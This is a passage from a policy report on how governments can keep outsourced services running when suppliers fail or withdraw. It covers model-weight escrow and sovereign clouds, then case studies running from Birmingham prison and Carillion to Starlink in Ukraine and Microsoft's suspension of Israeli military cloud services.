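### Clouds that can run without the parent company

A partner that already operates the machines could keep the service running much more easily than one that received only the code. This is part of the appeal of "sovereign" clouds, which give local companies or staff more control. In France, Capgemini and Orange formed a company called Bleu to offer Microsoft's cloud and office software under French control. In Germany, SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud set out to do the same for the public sector, with German staff and data centres. Microsoft said in 2025 that it was already enabling both to keep operating if a court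 made it suspend services. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel describe a further partnership with Delos for times of crisis.

Amazon has kept ownership of its version, the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg. In 2025 it said it was designing this cloud to keep running if cut off from the rest of the world, and that authorised staff living in the EU would have access to a copy of the source code.

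A government can go further and run the software on its own machines. Microsoft offers "disconnected operations" for Azure Local, which runs its cloud software on a customer's premises. According to Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, customers can also run AI models on their own infrastructure in fully disconnected environments. They do not say which leading commercial models can be run this way.

These arrangements remove the immediate danger that someone abroad will switch the service off. They protect less well over a long period, because a disconnected system still needs security fixes and spare parts. A local operator might keep an email service running for months on the last version it received, but the service would become more exposed to attack with each new flaw the operator could not repair.

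### Escrow for model weights

No frontier AI provider is publicly known to have placed a leading model's weights in escrow for a government, although escrow companies sell the service. Codekeeper advertises daily automatic updates and a test that the deposited material can rebuild and run the customer's AI system, but its sales page is not evidence that any frontier developer has signed up.

Escrow of model weights avoids one weakness of ordinary software escrow, because nobody has to build a program from source code before using them. The deposit would still have to include the software that runs the model, the separate safeguards and the operating instructions. To verify the deposit, the escrow agent would need to load the model onto suitable chips and compare its answers with those of the live service. Even a working copy might not be enough to replace the whole service.

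Security is a larger obstacle. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip the safeguards from stolen weights and distribute the unrestricted model. A copy held by an escrow agent would give thieves another target. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting models against the most capable attackers, would keep weights in isolated enclaves, each within a single facility and with no direct network link to other enclaves. The agent would need its own enclave, and the developer would probably have to deliver the weights on encrypted drives. Daily updates over a network would be hard to reconcile with these rules, but delivery by hand might be frequent enough if the developer replaced its model only every few months.

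Special hardware might eventually make a deposit of model weights safer. *AI Security Priorities* proposes hardware that would protect weights after they leave the developer's possession and help verify commitments about who may use them. An agency might then hold a copy that worked only after an agreed release event, but the developer would have to trust the hardware to resist a government's attempts to open it early.

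*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments should instead use open-weight models, which developers publish for others to download. A supplier cannot withdraw a copy the government already has, and officials can modify it on isolated systems. This makes escrow unnecessary, but the government can choose only from the models that developers publish and must find its own computers and staff.

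An agency with a government-side deployment needs escrow less than it needs permission to keep using its installed copy. A licence to run that copy for 12 months after the supplier failed or the contract ended would be easier to negotiate than a deposit of the model's weights, because the developer would not have to send its files anywhere new. The developer might still insist that the licence end immediately if the agency broke the usage policy.

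## What happened when governments took over public services, and when they could not

Few of these preparations have faced a real emergency at an AI company, but governments have had to rescue many other outsourced services. In four of the cases below, a government took over from a private operator: a prison in Birmingham, a women's prison in Australia, several British rail franchises and the establishment that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. In the other three (London Underground maintenance, the Carillion group and the Post Office's computer system), contractual rights did little to protect the public. Only the two prison takeovers used a step-in right, and both governments also relied on a statute.

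### Birmingham prison, 2018

The security company G4S took over Birmingham prison from the public prison service in 2011, under a 15-year contract worth about £450 million. The contract gave the Ministry of Justice a right to step in. Separately, the Criminal Justice Act 1991 allows ministers to put a public official in charge of a private prison if its director has lost control or is likely to. As a milder remedy, officials could declare a cell unfit for use and withhold payment for it if G4S did not fix it.

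Michael Spurr, then head of the prison service, described the prison's decline in the Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). G4S improved the prison in its first few years, but conditions became harder from 2014 and prisoners rioted in December 2016. The prison service moved out more than 550 men while G4S repaired the damage, then filled the prison again by June 2017. By September Spurr was worried enough to visit. In November G4S agreed to close a wing with 116 places, which cost it £150,000 a month. More than 40% of the staff G4S recruited were leaving.

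Formal action began only in March 2018, when officials issued improvement notices. G4S responded with a plan that included writing job descriptions for cleaners. Neil Richards, who took charge of private prison contracts that May, told MPs that he had walked round the Victorian wings and then sat in a meeting about progress on a plan that was plainly not working. He proposed to withdraw the certificates for 300 cells. G4S disputed his right to do so, and on his next visit he took six cells out of use.

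The prison service had its own reason to hesitate, because the number of prisoners in England and Wales had risen by 1,600 between May and August 2017 and it had almost run out of places. Declaring 300 cells unfit would have punished G4S, but the service would then have had to find 300 beds elsewhere. When a buyer cannot do without a service, penalizing the supplier may hurt the buyer just as much.

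An unannounced inspection in August 2018 found the prison in an appalling state, and the chief inspector sent ministers an urgent notification, a formal warning that requires a public response. Civil Service World's *MoJ takes control of Birmingham prison from G4S amid safety concerns* quotes him criticising the "inertia" of both the people running the prison and the officials who monitored the contract. Spurr replied that his staff had known how bad things were and that the only fair question was whether they should have acted sooner. The notices support his claim that staff knew. They also suggest that staff should have acted sooner, since the remedies he tried between September 2017 and August 2018 did not stop the decline.

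The Ministry of Justice took over on 20 August, within days of the warning. It could move so quickly because it had already chosen a governor. Paul Newton, an experienced public sector governor, had joined the contract management team at the beginning of July to be ready. The ministry sent in about 30 experienced officers and cut the prison's capacity by 300. G4S's staff kept working under the new management.

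Spurr said G4S could not have done the same because it had only five other prisons from which to borrow experienced officers, while the public service had 104. Newton said he started with the basics. His staff counted the prisoners properly, checked the cells every day, cleared the rubbish from the site and repaired 81 broken windows in the one Victorian wing still open. Any experienced prison governor would have known how to begin this work without special knowledge of G4S's methods. But Newton found that decisions took longer than he liked, because he was a public governor in what was still legally a private prison.

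G4S was still paid under the contract but had to cover the extra cost of the step-in. The Ministry of Justice's *Birmingham prison contract ended* (2019) puts the final settlement at £9.9 million, including some money for essential maintenance. Ministers had promised that the takeover would cost the taxpayer nothing extra, but outsiders cannot check whether they kept that promise because the details of the claim were commercially confidential. The settlement also could not return the experienced officers whom other prisons had lent to Birmingham when the whole service was short of them.

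The ministry meant the step-in to last six months. It originally intended to step out and return the prison to G4S, according to Civil Service World's *G4S loses Birmingham prison contract as MoJ retains control*. Stewart (2019), in *Birmingham Prison*, a written answer he gave as prisons minister, said that the hand-back had to be safe and that the original problems had to be cured and unlikely to recur. In February 2019 the ministry extended the step-in because the prison was still "fragile", as Bulman (2019) reported in *Birmingham Prison*. In April, instead of returning the prison, it agreed with G4S to end the contract seven years early. The staff transferred to the public service on 1 July, a little over ten months after the takeover.

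The longer-term results are mixed. In 2018 inspectors gave HMP Birmingham the lowest possible mark in all four of their tests. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Using failure to drive transformational change* describes a prison "transformed" by early 2023. But the inspectorate's *Report on an unannounced inspection of HMP Birmingham* (2026) records that by October 2025 the prison's marks for safety and respect had fallen from good to "not sufficiently good". About a third of random drug tests were positive. Three Victorian wings were still closed because the contractor refurbishing them had gone into administration, and the chief inspector wrote that the project had squandered tens of millions of pounds. On a return visit, the inspectorate found that by June 2026 violence had fallen but remained high, and self-harm was below the level at similar prisons.

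The takeover therefore rescued the prison, but it is weaker evidence that the public sector runs prisons better. The state brought in more experienced staff for fewer prisoners, which would probably have helped G4S too. Inspectors also issued urgent notifications for public prisons at Nottingham, Exeter and Bedford in the same year.

### The women's prison at Deer Park, 2000

Corrections Corporation of Australia opened a women's prison at Deer Park, on the edge of Melbourne, in 1996. It was the first private women's prison outside the United States. Victoria's state government could serve default notices if the company broke the contract. The contract and the state's Corrections Act also allowed the government to appoint an administrator to run the prison.

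The company received three default notices. *Reading the fine print* (Hodge and Boulot, 2016), a teaching case on Victoria's private prisons, describes how the state's corrections commissioner struggled to make either the company or the department's own contract managers accept what the contract required. Trust between the two sides broke down. In September 2000 the commissioner reported problems including frequent self-harm, assaults on officers and inadequate procedures for preventing suicide (George, 2000, *Women Prisoners as Customers*). Staff had used tear gas on the women twice in three months in 1999. The commissioner had complained in reports for four years about several of these problems and about the company's misreporting of incidents.

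George argues that enforcing the contract became so expensive and legally complicated that it deterred the government from pressing for reform. She was a critic of the prison and wrote as the dispute ended, but the sequence of events fits her argument. A default notice is supposed to give the supplier a reason to improve, but the government had to issue three before it acted.

On 3 October 2000 the government appointed an administrator, who arrived with state prison staff. They kept the 161 women locked in their cells until each had been told what was happening. According to Astudillo (2000), the operation then passed to CORE, a government agency that already ran the state's ten public prisons. The article, *Private prisons to remain in Victoria despite government takeover of women's jail*, was written for a socialist website opposed to private prisons.

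The company still owned the building after the takeover. On 2 November, 30 days after taking control, the government announced that it would buy the prison for A$20.2 million. Birmingham had required no purchase because the state already owned the site. An authority that takes over a service in a building it does not own may have to negotiate the building's price while its staff are working there.

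The prison has remained public, but there is little evidence on whether the women were better off. In 2009 Australian newspapers reported that drugs were easy to get there and that overdoses had risen sharply. The effect on Victoria's later contracts is clearer. For two prisons it commissioned in 2003, the state employed the guards itself and paid private companies only to build and maintain the premises. Those contracts let officials make spot checks and audit the companies' performance figures. Hodge and Boulot report that when the state's auditor-general looked in 2010, the department had not audited the figures at all. By 2014 Victoria was again willing to hire a private company to guard prisoners, under a much more detailed contract.

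### British rail franchises, from 2009

A rail franchise gave a private company the right to run trains on certain routes for several years. The company received a subsidy or, on profitable routes, paid the government. If the company defaulted, the Department for Transport could terminate the contract. The Railways Act 1993 required the department to secure a replacement service when a franchise ended without a successor, so it did not need to step in. It met this duty through a state-owned standby operator, known in the industry as the "operator of last resort".

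National Express began running trains on the East Coast line between London and Edinburgh in December 2007, having promised the government £1.4 billion by 2015. The recession cut its income, and the Department for Transport refused to renegotiate. In July 2009 the company said it would put no more money into the franchise. The department set up a public company, Directly Operated Railways, which took over that November with the same staff and trains. It kept the service running for more than five years and returned about £1 billion to the government, less than National Express had promised.

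In March 2015 the department handed the line to a company owned by Stagecoach and Virgin, which promised to pay £3.3 billion over eight years. Passenger income fell short again. In February 2018 the transport secretary told Parliament that the company had broken a financial condition of its contract and would run out of money within months. The department terminated the franchise that June, and a new state company, London North Eastern Railway, took over. Stagecoach lost nearly £200 million. The government could no longer collect the rest of the £3.3 billion and has since received whatever the line earns.

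The House of Commons Transport Committee blamed the companies for bidding too much and the department for believing them. Having a standby operator may have made the department less afraid of this kind of mistake, because the trains could keep running if a bid failed. The department could also refuse to give National Express better terms in 2009, whereas a government without a substitute might have had to agree to them.

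The state operator took over Northern in March 2020 because the franchise had run short of money after years of poor service. It took over Southeastern in October 2021 because the company had failed to declare more than £25 million that it owed the government. It took over TransPennine Express in May 2023, when the department declined to renew an expiring contract after months of cancellations. In 2024 Parliament made public operation the normal arrangement instead of a fallback, and the remaining franchises began to transfer as their contracts ended, starting with South Western Railway in May 2025.

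These transfers have gone very smoothly, and most passengers would have noticed at most a new name on the train. Improving a poor service has taken much longer. Northern was still cancelling many Sunday trains in 2024, four years after the takeover, because the state had inherited its staff on their existing terms, and many conductors in north-west England did not have to work on Sundays.

### The Atomic Weapons Establishment, 2021

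The Atomic Weapons Establishment makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, mainly at two sites in Berkshire that the Ministry of Defence owns. From 2000 a private consortium managed the company that employed the workers. By 2020 the consortium's members were Lockheed Martin, Serco and Jacobs. The contract was due to run until 2025, but the ministry could end it earlier and did so without using a step-in clause.

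The takeover followed long-running delays and cost overruns rather than a sudden emergency. In January 2020 the National Audit Office reported that the forecast cost of a new warhead assembly building had risen from £734 million to £1.8 billion and that it was more than six years late. The ministry was already bearing most of the cost of such overruns. In November 2020 it announced that it would take ownership of the operating company, and it did so on 1 July 2021.

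The ministry had eight months to prepare, and it kept the same company, workforce and safety licences, changing only the owner. It stopped paying the consortium to manage the work and took full responsibility for managing it. Much of the establishment's performance is secret, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether public ownership has improved it. The transfer shows that a government can take control of an extremely complicated technical operation without understanding every part of it on the first day, as long as the people who do understand it stay.

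### Metronet, 2007

In 2003 London Underground, the public body that runs the Tube, signed two 30-year contracts with Metronet to maintain and renew nine of its lines. Five companies owned Metronet and also did much of the work. London Underground could pay Metronet less if its service was poor, and an independent arbiter decided how much extra Metronet could charge if its costs rose. If Metronet became insolvent, a special form of administration under the Greater London Authority Act 1999 would keep the work going.

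Metronet overspent badly. In the summer of 2007 it asked the arbiter for £551 million in extra payments under one of the contracts, and he provisionally allowed £121 million. Metronet could not continue on those terms and went into administration on 18 July. Transport for London, London Underground's parent body, lent the administrator money to keep the maintenance going. It took over Metronet's work and staff in May 2008, and the trains ran throughout the ten months of administration.

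The public lost money because London Underground had guaranteed 95% of Metronet's borrowing. The guarantee made the loans cheaper. But PFI contracts rely on lenders to notice trouble early and rescue a failing project, and Metronet's lenders had less reason to do this because they risked only 5% of what they lent.

In February 2008 the Department for Transport provided £1.7 billion so that London Underground could buy back the guaranteed debt. The National Audit Office estimated the direct loss to taxpayers at between £170 million and £410 million. The loss was much smaller than the payment because London Underground would otherwise have repaid the debt gradually through Metronet's charges, and it had received some useful work for the money. The National Audit Office also found that the public bodies lacked good information about Metronet's costs and relied too much on its owners and lenders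 to control them.

A step-in right would not have prevented this loss. London Underground could have put its own engineers in charge of the track in 2006, but it would still have owed the banks their 95%.

### Carillion, 2018

Carillion's public sector customers had the usual rights to deduct payments and terminate contracts, and some contracts also let them step in. The company announced an £845 million write-down in July 2017, so the government had six months' warning before the courts put Carillion into liquidation on 15 January 2018. Officials used the time to make contingency plans, but the quality of these varied between departments.

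The Official Receiver ran Carillion's services while he found other organisations to take over its contracts. Most went to other private firms. For the prisons that Carillion had maintained, the Ministry of Justice created a new public company, Gov Facility Services, which took on the staff. By August 2018 he had transferred the last of the contracts. Nearly 14,000 employees had moved to new employers, and about 2,800 had lost their jobs.

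The Cabinet Office's £150 million kept services running, but in June 2018 the National Audit Office reported an estimated loss of £148 million. Daily services such as cleaning and school meals continued with little disruption, but construction suffered much more. The Royal Liverpool hospital, which was close to completion when Carillion failed, opened in October 2022, more than five years late. Construction is harder to continue because the existing workers have no daily routine to carry on, and a new contractor first has to find out what the old one did wrong.

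Carillion warned that a high-risk rating might cause it to collapse. Similarly, the PFI Centre of Excellence advises authorities that demanding every permitted deduction may be poor value if it makes the project company insolvent.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office, a state-owned company, has relied on Fujitsu since 1999 for Horizon, the accounting system that records branch sales and calculates how much money each branch should hold. Horizon grew out of a 1996 contract with ICL, a British computer company that Fujitsu later absorbed. Fujitsu's engineers maintained the software and could alter branch accounts remotely.

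The Post Office could obtain detailed transaction records from Fujitsu, but the price covered only a limited number of requests each year. It could also have ended the contract, but its branches could not trade without the Horizon system. Nothing in the public record suggests that the Post Office ever tried to take over running it from Fujitsu, and it is hard to see who would have done the work.

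The Post Office's Horizon accounting system had faults that could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that the sub-postmasters who ran its branches repay the shortfalls, and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. Other bodies brought further prosecutions, and by 2015 courts had convicted over 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence. In 2019 the High Court found that the original system had not been remotely robust. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions. By mid-2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in redress.

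A stronger step-in clause would probably not have saved the sub-postmasters. They had complained from the start, *Computer Weekly* published their stories in 2009, and independent investigators reported faults in 2013. The Post Office held the contractual rights, but for years it denied that there was an emergency. Step-in rights protect the public only if the authority that holds them is willing to believe the evidence. The sub-postmasters had the most reason to investigate Horizon, but they had no rights under Fujitsu's contract.

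The attempts to replace Horizon are closer to an ordinary problem of dependence. The Post Office hired IBM in 2015 to build a replacement for part of it and abandoned the project the following year. It later tried to move the existing system from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud, but gave that up too after spending about £31 million. It then planned to write a new system with its own programmers. The estimated cost rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion and the expected completion date slipped by as much as five years before the Post Office decided to buy an existing product instead.

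Each failure left the Post Office needing Fujitsu for longer. In late 2025 it extended the contract again, to March 2027, when Horizon will have been in use for more than 27 years. Fujitsu had already apologised for its part in the scandal and stopped bidding for new government work. The Post Office wanted to end the arrangement and Fujitsu had little wish to continue it, but neither could withdraw without closing the branches.

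### Four conditions for a workable takeover

Four conditions help explain why some of these services changed hands in a day and Horizon could not in 25 years: the staff who know the work stay, the assets stay where they are, a standby operator is ready to take charge, and the authority has enough warning to prepare.

| Case | Route to public control | Staff stayed | Assets stayed in place | Standby operator | Early warning |
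|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham prison | Step-in right and statute | Yes, with reinforcements | Yes | Public prison service | Almost a year |
| Deer Park | Step-in right and statute | Unclear; the state sent its own | Yes, but the state had to buy them | State prison agency | Three default notices |
| Rail franchises | Termination or expiry, backed by a statutory duty | Yes | Yes | State rail operator | Usually months |
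| Atomic Weapons Establishment | Early end to the contract, then ownership | Yes | Yes | The existing company | Eight months, set by the ministry |
| Metronet | Special administration, then transfer | Yes | Yes | Transport for London | Some, with poor cost information |
| Carillion | Liquidation, then transfer to many buyers | Mostly | Mostly | None for most contracts | Six months |
| Horizon | None | No transfer | With Fujitsu | None | Many years, which the Post Office disregarded |

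Staff seem to matter most on the first morning of a takeover. In every successful takeover except perhaps Deer Park, most of the existing staff kept working through the change. The TUPE rules, which transfer workers to the new provider, help most where a group of employees serves one contract, as prison officers and train drivers do.

Fixed assets make it harder for a departing supplier to take the service with it. G4S could not keep Birmingham prison, and National Express could not keep the track. The trains belonged to leasing companies, which were willing to lease them to the next operator. The A$20.2 million bill at Deer Park arose because ownership had been left with the supplier, but the government could still obtain the building. Fujitsu, however, kept Horizon's data centres and much of the knowledge of how the software worked.

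A standby operator is expensive to maintain if it has no other work. The two prison services avoided this problem because they already ran other prisons. The railway's standby operator began as a small public company with managers and advisers who could take over an existing workforce. Carillion's collapse showed the limit of both arrangements, because hundreds of services needed a new operator at once.

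The ministry acted on the warnings at Birmingham by appointing Newton seven weeks before the takeover, although it might have acted much earlier. The PFI Centre of Excellence recommends preparing for termination while still negotiating, because a long dispute can turn suddenly into insolvency. It also points authorities to the lenders' reports, which they may overlook. Lenders hear of trouble sooner because loan agreements usually set lower alarm thresholds than the main contract does, and some PFI contracts entitle the authority to see the same reports.

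The four conditions concern whether a service can continue, and an authority could satisfy all of them and still lose a great deal of money. Metronet came close to this. Its staff and tunnels stayed, and Transport for London was there to take over, but the public sector had to pay because of the guarantee. The conditions also don't ensure that the service will be good afterwards. In Lancashire, Sunday trains were still poor after the government took over.

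### How much the cases can support

These seven cases cannot show how often takeovers succeed, or how often the threat of one is enough. They are well documented largely because something went badly wrong or a minister had to explain a decision to Parliament. Auditors rarely write reports about contractors that improved after a warning. Most distressed PFI projects never reach termination, according to the PFI Centre of Excellence. Port Phillip, another private prison in Victoria, also received a default notice but stayed in private hands.

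These cases are also poor evidence about which of the four conditions matters most. Prisons and railways tend to have all four, while Horizon lacked three and the Post Office wasted the fourth. The comparison would be more informative if the Post Office had owned the data centres but not employed the engineers, or the reverse. Horizon is also the only software case, and it is unusual because the Post Office refused to admit the faults, so a better-run customer might have replaced Fujitsu in ten years.

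The cases are fairly good evidence that a government can take over a large, complicated service at short notice when the workers and buildings stay and an experienced public body is ready to manage them. This has happened in two countries and several kinds of service, under contracts with very different wording. The wording seems to have mattered less than whether someone was available to do the work. This is reason to doubt that a step-in clause alone would be enough for a service without those advantages, though one software case cannot prove it.

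Despite its failings, Fujitsu kept Horizon running throughout, so the Post Office never learned what would happen to its branches if Fujitsu switched the system off.

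## Cloud and satellite services that the supplier can switch off

The Ministry of Justice could take over Birmingham prison because the building and most of the staff stayed. A government that rents cloud computing or satellite links has no site to enter and no workforce to manage, and the supplier can stop the service from another continent by changing a setting on the customer's account. Step-in rights protect a buyer when a supplier stays but performs badly, whereas the main risk for these buyers is that the supplier withdraws.

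A government can own some of the equipment and still lose the service. An army that buys a satellite terminal can use it only while the operator accepts its signal. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, assured MPs that the company's British infrastructure was "not on wheels". That infrastructure would stay in Britain after a dispute with the US government, but a ministry could not use it if Microsoft had closed the ministry's account.

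A supplier may withdraw a service for its own reasons or because its home government has ordered it to. The contract binds the supplier, but the home government has usually made no commitment to the buyer.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's army came to depend on it to fly drones and direct artillery. Foreign governments, donors and SpaceX itself paid for many of the terminals and subscriptions that Ukrainian units used.

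In September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas that included Kherson, according to three people familiar with the order. Reuters published their account in July 2025, and Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025) reproduces it. Liza Brovko, summarising the report for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, writes that at least a hundred terminals were deactivated. Drones lost their connections and artillery units struggled to find targets. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* reports that, according to a Ukrainian military official, an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later recaptured Kherson and Beryslav.

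SpaceX disputes the report as inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. The evidence for the blackout is stronger than for the order, because Ukrainian officials confirmed the failures, while the account of the order comes from unnamed sources. SpaceX also restricted service in Russian-held territory to keep Russian troops from using it, which may explain some of the failures that autumn, since Ukrainian units could lose their signal as they advanced. The restriction would not explain terminals that engineers switched off on instruction, as the sources say they did.

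In a better-known episode, near Crimea, Musk refused to start a service. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage there was already off and Musk had refused an urgent request to turn it on. The difference matters for drafting because a clause that forbids a supplier to suspend an existing service would not oblige it to extend that service to a new place or use.

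In September 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, said that the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available in a war, and that without them such systems were only a convenience in peacetime. The Pentagon had confirmed in June that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, but it did not disclose the terms. The US Space Force then signed a one-year contract worth up to $70 million for Starshield, SpaceX's military service. Musk said that the government would own Starshield and the Space Force would control it, but the Space Force described its first contract as a service delivered over the ordinary Starlink satellites, with its own service-level agreement. Isaacson has said that SpaceX gave the US military control over where some of the Ukrainian equipment worked. The published record does not show whether any of these contracts forbids SpaceX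 from cutting coverage during a battle.

Giving that control to the Pentagon would solve the Pentagon's problem but only part of Ukraine's. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal. Musk called the report false, and the following month he promised never to turn off Ukraine's terminals. His public promise gives Ukraine some assurance, since breaking it would embarrass him, but Ukraine could hardly enforce it in court.

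Remote control can also help the customer. In early 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals and blocked the others, which cut off Russian units that had obtained Starlink equipment through middlemen. A contract that barred the operator from ever disabling a terminal would have prevented this.

### The prosecutor's email

Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft email after President Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. It cited court staff, and Microsoft had not answered its request for comment, according to the extract in Nexa (2025).

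Microsoft (2025) then told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". It added that at no point had it ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, repeated the denial in June (heise online, *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). Microsoft was denying that it had cut off the institution. It accepted that one official had lost his account but did not say who had disconnected him.

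Milward went further before MPs in February 2026, saying the decision was the court's, not Microsoft's. Martin Wrigley, one of the MPs, objected that Khan had no reason to give up his own account. Milward answered that the court could switch its users on and off, just as Parliament's IT service can. Microsoft later apologised for an "inaccuracy" in this evidence and asked Parliament to correct it, according to *The Register*'s summary in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*.

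Khan lost the account because of the sanctions, and Microsoft took part in the process, but it remains unclear who disconnected him and how much choice the court had. If Microsoft told the court that keeping Khan's account would endanger everyone else's, the court might have reluctantly removed him itself. The result for another customer would be much the same whether the supplier or the customer disconnected the account.

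In June 2025, British ministers were asked how they would ensure that foreign suppliers could not unexpectedly withdraw software from public bodies. Their reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), began by noting that Microsoft had strongly denied the reports. The denial was relevant to Khan's case but gave little indication of what would happen if a supplier did withdraw software.

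### Sanctions on the whole court

By September 2026 the ICC had stopped using Microsoft's software in case of further sanctions, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). But replacing an American supplier with a European one did not remove the risk. That month ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions, the Russian trade outlet CNews (2026) reported. A European company may still need American banks, software or customers, and US sanctions can threaten its access to all of them.

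On 9 October the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court itself. *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) first described the sanctions as cutting the court off from American technology companies and giving US businesses six months to end their dealings with it. The actual terms were milder, because the US Treasury issued four licences the same day. One of them, General License 14, covers telecommunications and enterprise software, according to *October 9, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026), a post on a sanctions blog. According to *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (Xinhua, 2026), a 180-day limit applies only to a separate licence, for transactions that maintain the court's operations. The software licence has no end date, according to a report in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* relayed by the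 Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026).

The exemption gives some support to Milward's argument that the US government has little interest in cutting off customers of one of America's largest exports. Asked about it, the State Department said it often grants exemptions that serve US economic and security interests. But the court's access to American software now depends on a permission the Treasury can withdraw. Three of the court's judges are suing to overturn the sanctions on them and the underlying order, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

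### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military intelligence unit is much better documented, because the company announced it. On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls it had collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft opened a formal review led by an outside law firm and said its standard terms prohibited such use.

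On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain subscriptions of a unit within Israel's defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI services. The review had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft left its other work for the ministry in place, and Smith stressed that its cybersecurity services to Israel would continue.

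Microsoft made this decision without reading the customer's files, because its privacy commitments prohibited it. The reviewers relied on the company's own accounts, internal documents and messages. Smith acknowledged that *The Guardian*'s sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain. A supplier can therefore have full power to stop a service but know too little about how the customer uses it. It may miss a serious violation for years, or suspend a customer because of a press report that turns out to be wrong.

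The withdrawal may also have come too late to affect the surveillance much. The unit, known as Unit 8200, appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to extracts from *The Guardian* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. An unexpected suspension would have been far more disruptive. A customer can keep operating after losing its cloud service if it has enough warning and another supplier is willing to take the work.

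### Project Nimbus

Israel had tried to prevent this kind of suspension in an earlier contract. Under Project Nimbus, a 2021 deal worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to its ministries and armed forces. When the government announced the deal, a finance ministry lawyer said the tender terms would not let the companies shut down services in response to a boycott campaign or deny them to particular government bodies.

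*The Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported further details in October 2025 from leaked finance ministry documents. The contract reportedly bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service, and makes them liable for financial penalties if they do. Officials wanted this protection because they feared employees, shareholders or foreign courts might press the companies to withdraw. Microsoft also bid for the work, and sources told the newspaper that the company had hurt its chances by refusing some Israeli demands.

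Google has said that the Israeli ministries using its commercial cloud agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. But if the leaked terms are accurate, Google may be unable to enforce those policies in the usual way. Neither the companies nor the Israeli government has published the full contract, so outsiders cannot check how it affects those policies.

The Nimbus term reportedly prevents the suppliers from cutting off the buyer's service, whereas the General Services Administration's AI clause gives the American government, as the buyer, the right to suspend its use of a model at any time. A government could reasonably want both, since it might need to halt a faulty service but also depend on a working one.

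Ordinary cloud terms, by contrast, usually let the supplier suspend a customer that fails to pay, breaks the usage policy or endangers other customers. A buyer could ask for limits on suspension that are less absolute than those in the Nimbus contract. The contract might, for example, let the supplier isolate a hacked account at once, but require 90 days' notice and an arbitrator's ruling before it suspended a ministry over a disputed use. The ministry would have time to move its work elsewhere, and the supplier would not have to support indefinitely a use it objected to. The clause would also have to cover slowing the service or withholding updates, which a supplier could do while leaving the account open.

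The main objection to an absolute promise is that it removes a check on the government. Microsoft could stop providing storage for what it regarded as mass surveillance because its contract allowed it. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Google and Amazon would have to pay penalties for doing the same. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, called Microsoft's decision a positive step and wrote to the other two companies about their human rights commitments. Neither gave a substantive reply. An AI developer that accepted such a clause for a hosted model could no longer cut off a government for breaking the developer's usage policy, including limits on military use like Anthropic's.

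### A promise against the supplier's own government

A supplier's promise not to suspend service is easiest to enforce when the supplier is free to keep it. Suppose a cloud company's employees demand that it stop serving a defence ministry, but the contract sets a $50 million penalty for stopping. The company would probably continue the service. If it didn't, the ministry could collect the penalty from the company's local subsidiary or ask a local court to order the service to continue.

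A supplier has more reason to break its contract when its home state orders it to. The sanctions on the ICC rest on Executive Order 14203, which OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, reprints in its regulations. Like most American sanctions orders, it applies despite any earlier contract. An American company that wilfully defied it could face criminal prosecution, and no American court would order the company to keep its promise. Paying the $50 million penalty would then cost the company less than defying the order.

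The buyer's own courts might take a different view, especially if the contract is under local law. They could award damages and seize the supplier's local assets, but money would not restore the service. An order to keep a local data centre running would be more useful if the people there could run it without help from abroad.

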